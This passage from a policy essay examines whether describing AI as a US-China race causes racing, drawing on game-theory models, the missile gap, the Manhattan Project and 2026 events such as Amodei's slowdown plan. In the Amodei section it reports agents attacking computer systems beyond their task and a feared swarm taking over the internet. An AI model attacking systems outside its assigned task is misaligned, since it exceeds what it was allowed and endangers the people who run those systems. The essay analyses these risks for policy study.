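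Other models leave out the shared danger. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety procedures move faster and pay less, but they alone bear the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game, in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development for nine rounds on average. The unsafe choice always pays more in the current round, but it raises the chance that the company will lose everything at the end. These models are better suited to a faulty product that ruins its maker than to an AI system that nobody can control.

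### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. Leaders who believe they are in a race have less patience for safety work and less reason to talk to the other side, and their rivals may take the talk as a sign of hostile plans. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wanted politicians and researchers to describe AI as a shared project instead. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it.

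*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds a reason to expect such an effect. It argues that supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It replies that racing makes a country's opponent more likely to race too. If so, an American crash programme would be partly responsible for the Chinese programme it was meant to beat.

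The clearest examples of the race argument come from companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes comments that OpenAI and Google sent to the US government in March 2025, as it prepared its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would decide a global competition. OpenAI also argued that letting AI companies train on copyrighted material was a matter of national security.

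Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief makes sense only if speed brings a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down a lot, and a faster country without safeguards is a safer one. Abiri disputes all three assumptions. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

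The companies' comments show that they expected the argument to work on officials, not that it did, and companies that dislike regulation would have opposed it even without competition from China. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban said the country would lose the race without it. But the ban was part of a huge budget bill that members had many other reasons to support, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1.

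### The missile gap and the Manhattan Project

Governments have greatly overestimated rivals they were racing against. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy promised to close this "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

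Kennedy's administration kept expanding its missile force anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its own force in turn and overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970, which created the gap that Americans had feared in 1960 and had raced to close.

The Manhattan Project began because physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German effort was far behind. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project soon afterwards because its original purpose was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the government had other reasons to finish the work, including the war with Japan and the bomb's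 value against the Soviet Union.

In both cases, the government kept going after it learned that it had been wrong about its rival. That is a worrying precedent for officials who expect to slow down once AI is clearly under American control. But the cases are weaker evidence that framing causes races. The United States was at war with Germany and had good reason to fear the Soviet Union, so the hostility was real even though the estimates were wrong. The false beliefs affected how fast the government moved and how much it built, but probably not whether it competed.

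### The view that rivalry came first

The same may be true of AI. In July 2017, a year before Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. American companies were already competing for researchers and customers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames the current race on companies' pursuit of market share and investment. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because most uses of AI are not military. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race for profit with no government involved.

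On this reading, politicians who describe a race with China are reporting what they see, and better language would change little. The strongest argument for it is that a purely commercial race would still endanger people.

Even if national-security framing did not start the AI race, it may discourage the US government from stopping the American part of it. Only the government could do this. It can restrain all American developers at once, so that no company loses ground to another by being careful. But an official who sees those companies as the country's side in a contest with China has a reason not to use that power.

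### The September summit

Several events in 2026 make it possible to compare these readings, because the rivalry stayed much the same while the proposals differed. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after Donald Trump had rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round of talks in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

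*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced the incident line beforehand. Neither country accepted a limit on what it could build. On 29 September, Trump met the heads of the big technology companies at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

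The US Treasury has led much of the public discussion. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that earlier AI talks that month took place during trade consultations. On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the coming dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks were still due, and EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

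Security concerns probably helped bring about the incident channel. Rivals set up hotlines because each fears that the other will misread an accident as an attack, and a president can want a hotline while still wanting to win the race. The race argument blocked only a limit on development, which is a more demanding step. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity, while Xi said it had to develop under human control. This difference is a small piece of evidence against the view that rivalry alone determines what leaders say, although Xi's statement did not commit him to anything.

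### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed a slowdown while accepting much of the national-security argument. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

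His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. The evaluators matter because, as Fudenberg and Koh argue, a company can slow down more safely if it knows what its rivals are doing.

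Amodei's view of China limits the slowdown he can offer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's statement that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and explains that the democracies would slow down only by as much as they are ahead. But Amodei also hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. If the democracies' lead is shorter than that, they cannot gain the time by themselves, and the plan depends on China.

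People disagree about how large the lead is. Abiri's figures suggest that it is small and shrinking. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, replies that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Hyams is not neutral, since he sits on the board of a political fund that campaigns for AI safeguards. But the two claims are compatible, because a country can have far fewer chips and still release models that are almost as good.

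Amodei's critics object to his plan for opposing reasons. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump that winning matters most. Bauschard accepts that the United States must keep up with China but objects that Amodei never defines what counts as a lead. He argues that one country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers, and that it is unclear how a slightly better model would let China dominate anyone. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he warns that China might sabotage American projects if it expected a permanent American lead, and he adds that it might move against Taiwan.

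Karpf objects to Amodei's proposal for a reason unrelated to China. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the proposal, and Karpf does not think a company in that position should decide how fast everyone else may go.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and asked for laws limiting how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He still rejected a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. China's leaders may see that as an offer to cooperate on condition that they stay behind, which is roughly how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch plan.

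The security framing allowed Amodei to recommend a slowdown to people who worry about China, which a plain appeal to humanity might not have done. But it also limited the length of the slowdown, possibly to less time than he thinks safety requires.

### Distillation and export controls

How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends partly on how Chinese companies make progress. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Hyams concludes that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones probably will too, because they will have less to copy.

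If China is six months behind and its companies only copy American models, American companies can halve their speed and still be about six months ahead. If Chinese companies instead make all their progress themselves, the same slowdown would use up the lead in a year. The truth is probably in between. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason for China's gains, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

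The agencies' accusation could therefore support a slowdown as well as a race. If American companies prevented distillation, their lead would grow, and under Amodei's plan they could slow down more. So far nobody appears to have used the accusation to argue for a slowdown. It also did not prevent the September summit, so it has had almost no effect on restraint.

Hyams also observes that the Trump administration reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China while warning of a Chinese lead. That is hard to explain if fear of China determines American policy, but easier if commercial interests come first and officials use the security argument when it suits them.

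China has begun to treat AI as a national asset too. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but would still let foreigners use them through websites and apps. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. If the rules keep dangerous models away from criminals, they will make people outside China safer as well. But they would not slow AI development inside China, just as the American controls that slow China do not slow American companies.

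### OpenAI's limits and the Paris Call

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

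Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily cheat. He also thought the measure would push companies towards reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which it does not capture well.

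Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. National-security framing seems to have made little difference to this reason for restraint or to Kaplan's objections, which concerned measurement. The framing could become an obstacle later, because limits that bind only American companies would, like Amodei's plan, raise the question of China's progress.

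The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is also weak evidence about the effects of framing. Its signatories promised to have outside testing done "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign, as one would expect if rivalry prevents cooperation. But Google and Meta did not sign either, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so some non-signatories may have had commercial reasons. The text also sets no common limit on risk, so we cannot tell from it whether the two governments would have refused one for fear of losing a race.

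### Evidence that would settle the question

None of these cases shows security talk starting a race that would not otherwise have happened. There is better evidence that it limits how far American leaders will go to restrain a race, since Trump explicitly cited China to justify his refusal, as Amodei did for the maximum in his plan. Even in these cases, people may cite China to justify decisions they made for profit or growth.

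Better evidence would come from cases in which the framing changes while the rivalry stays the same, or the reverse.

| Evidence to collect | If the framing causes racing | If rivalry or profit causes it |
|---|---|---|
| The highest risk of losing control that officials would accept to stay ahead, after reading different briefings | Officials who read about China accept more risk | The briefings make little difference |
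| How long American companies test models before release | Testing gets shorter after officials warn of Chinese progress | Testing gets shorter after any competitor's release, American or Chinese |
| How careful companies are in countries where politicians seldom describe AI as a national contest | They take more care | They cut as many corners |
| Private records of decisions to weaken or delay safety rules | Officials who had no stake in the industry changed their minds because of China | Officials had already decided and added China as a justification |

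The briefing experiment would measure enmity almost exactly as Armstrong and colleagues defined it. Researchers could start with former officials and congressional staff, who are easier to recruit than serving ministers. They would need to ask about specific risks, such as a 1%, 5% or 10% chance of losing control, because nearly everyone will say in general terms that safety matters.

Data on testing times may soon be easier to get. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators who have employee-level access, and they could record when each round of testing began and ended and what competitors released during it. A few years of such records from several companies would show whether developers hurry more in response to a Chinese model than to an equally good American one.
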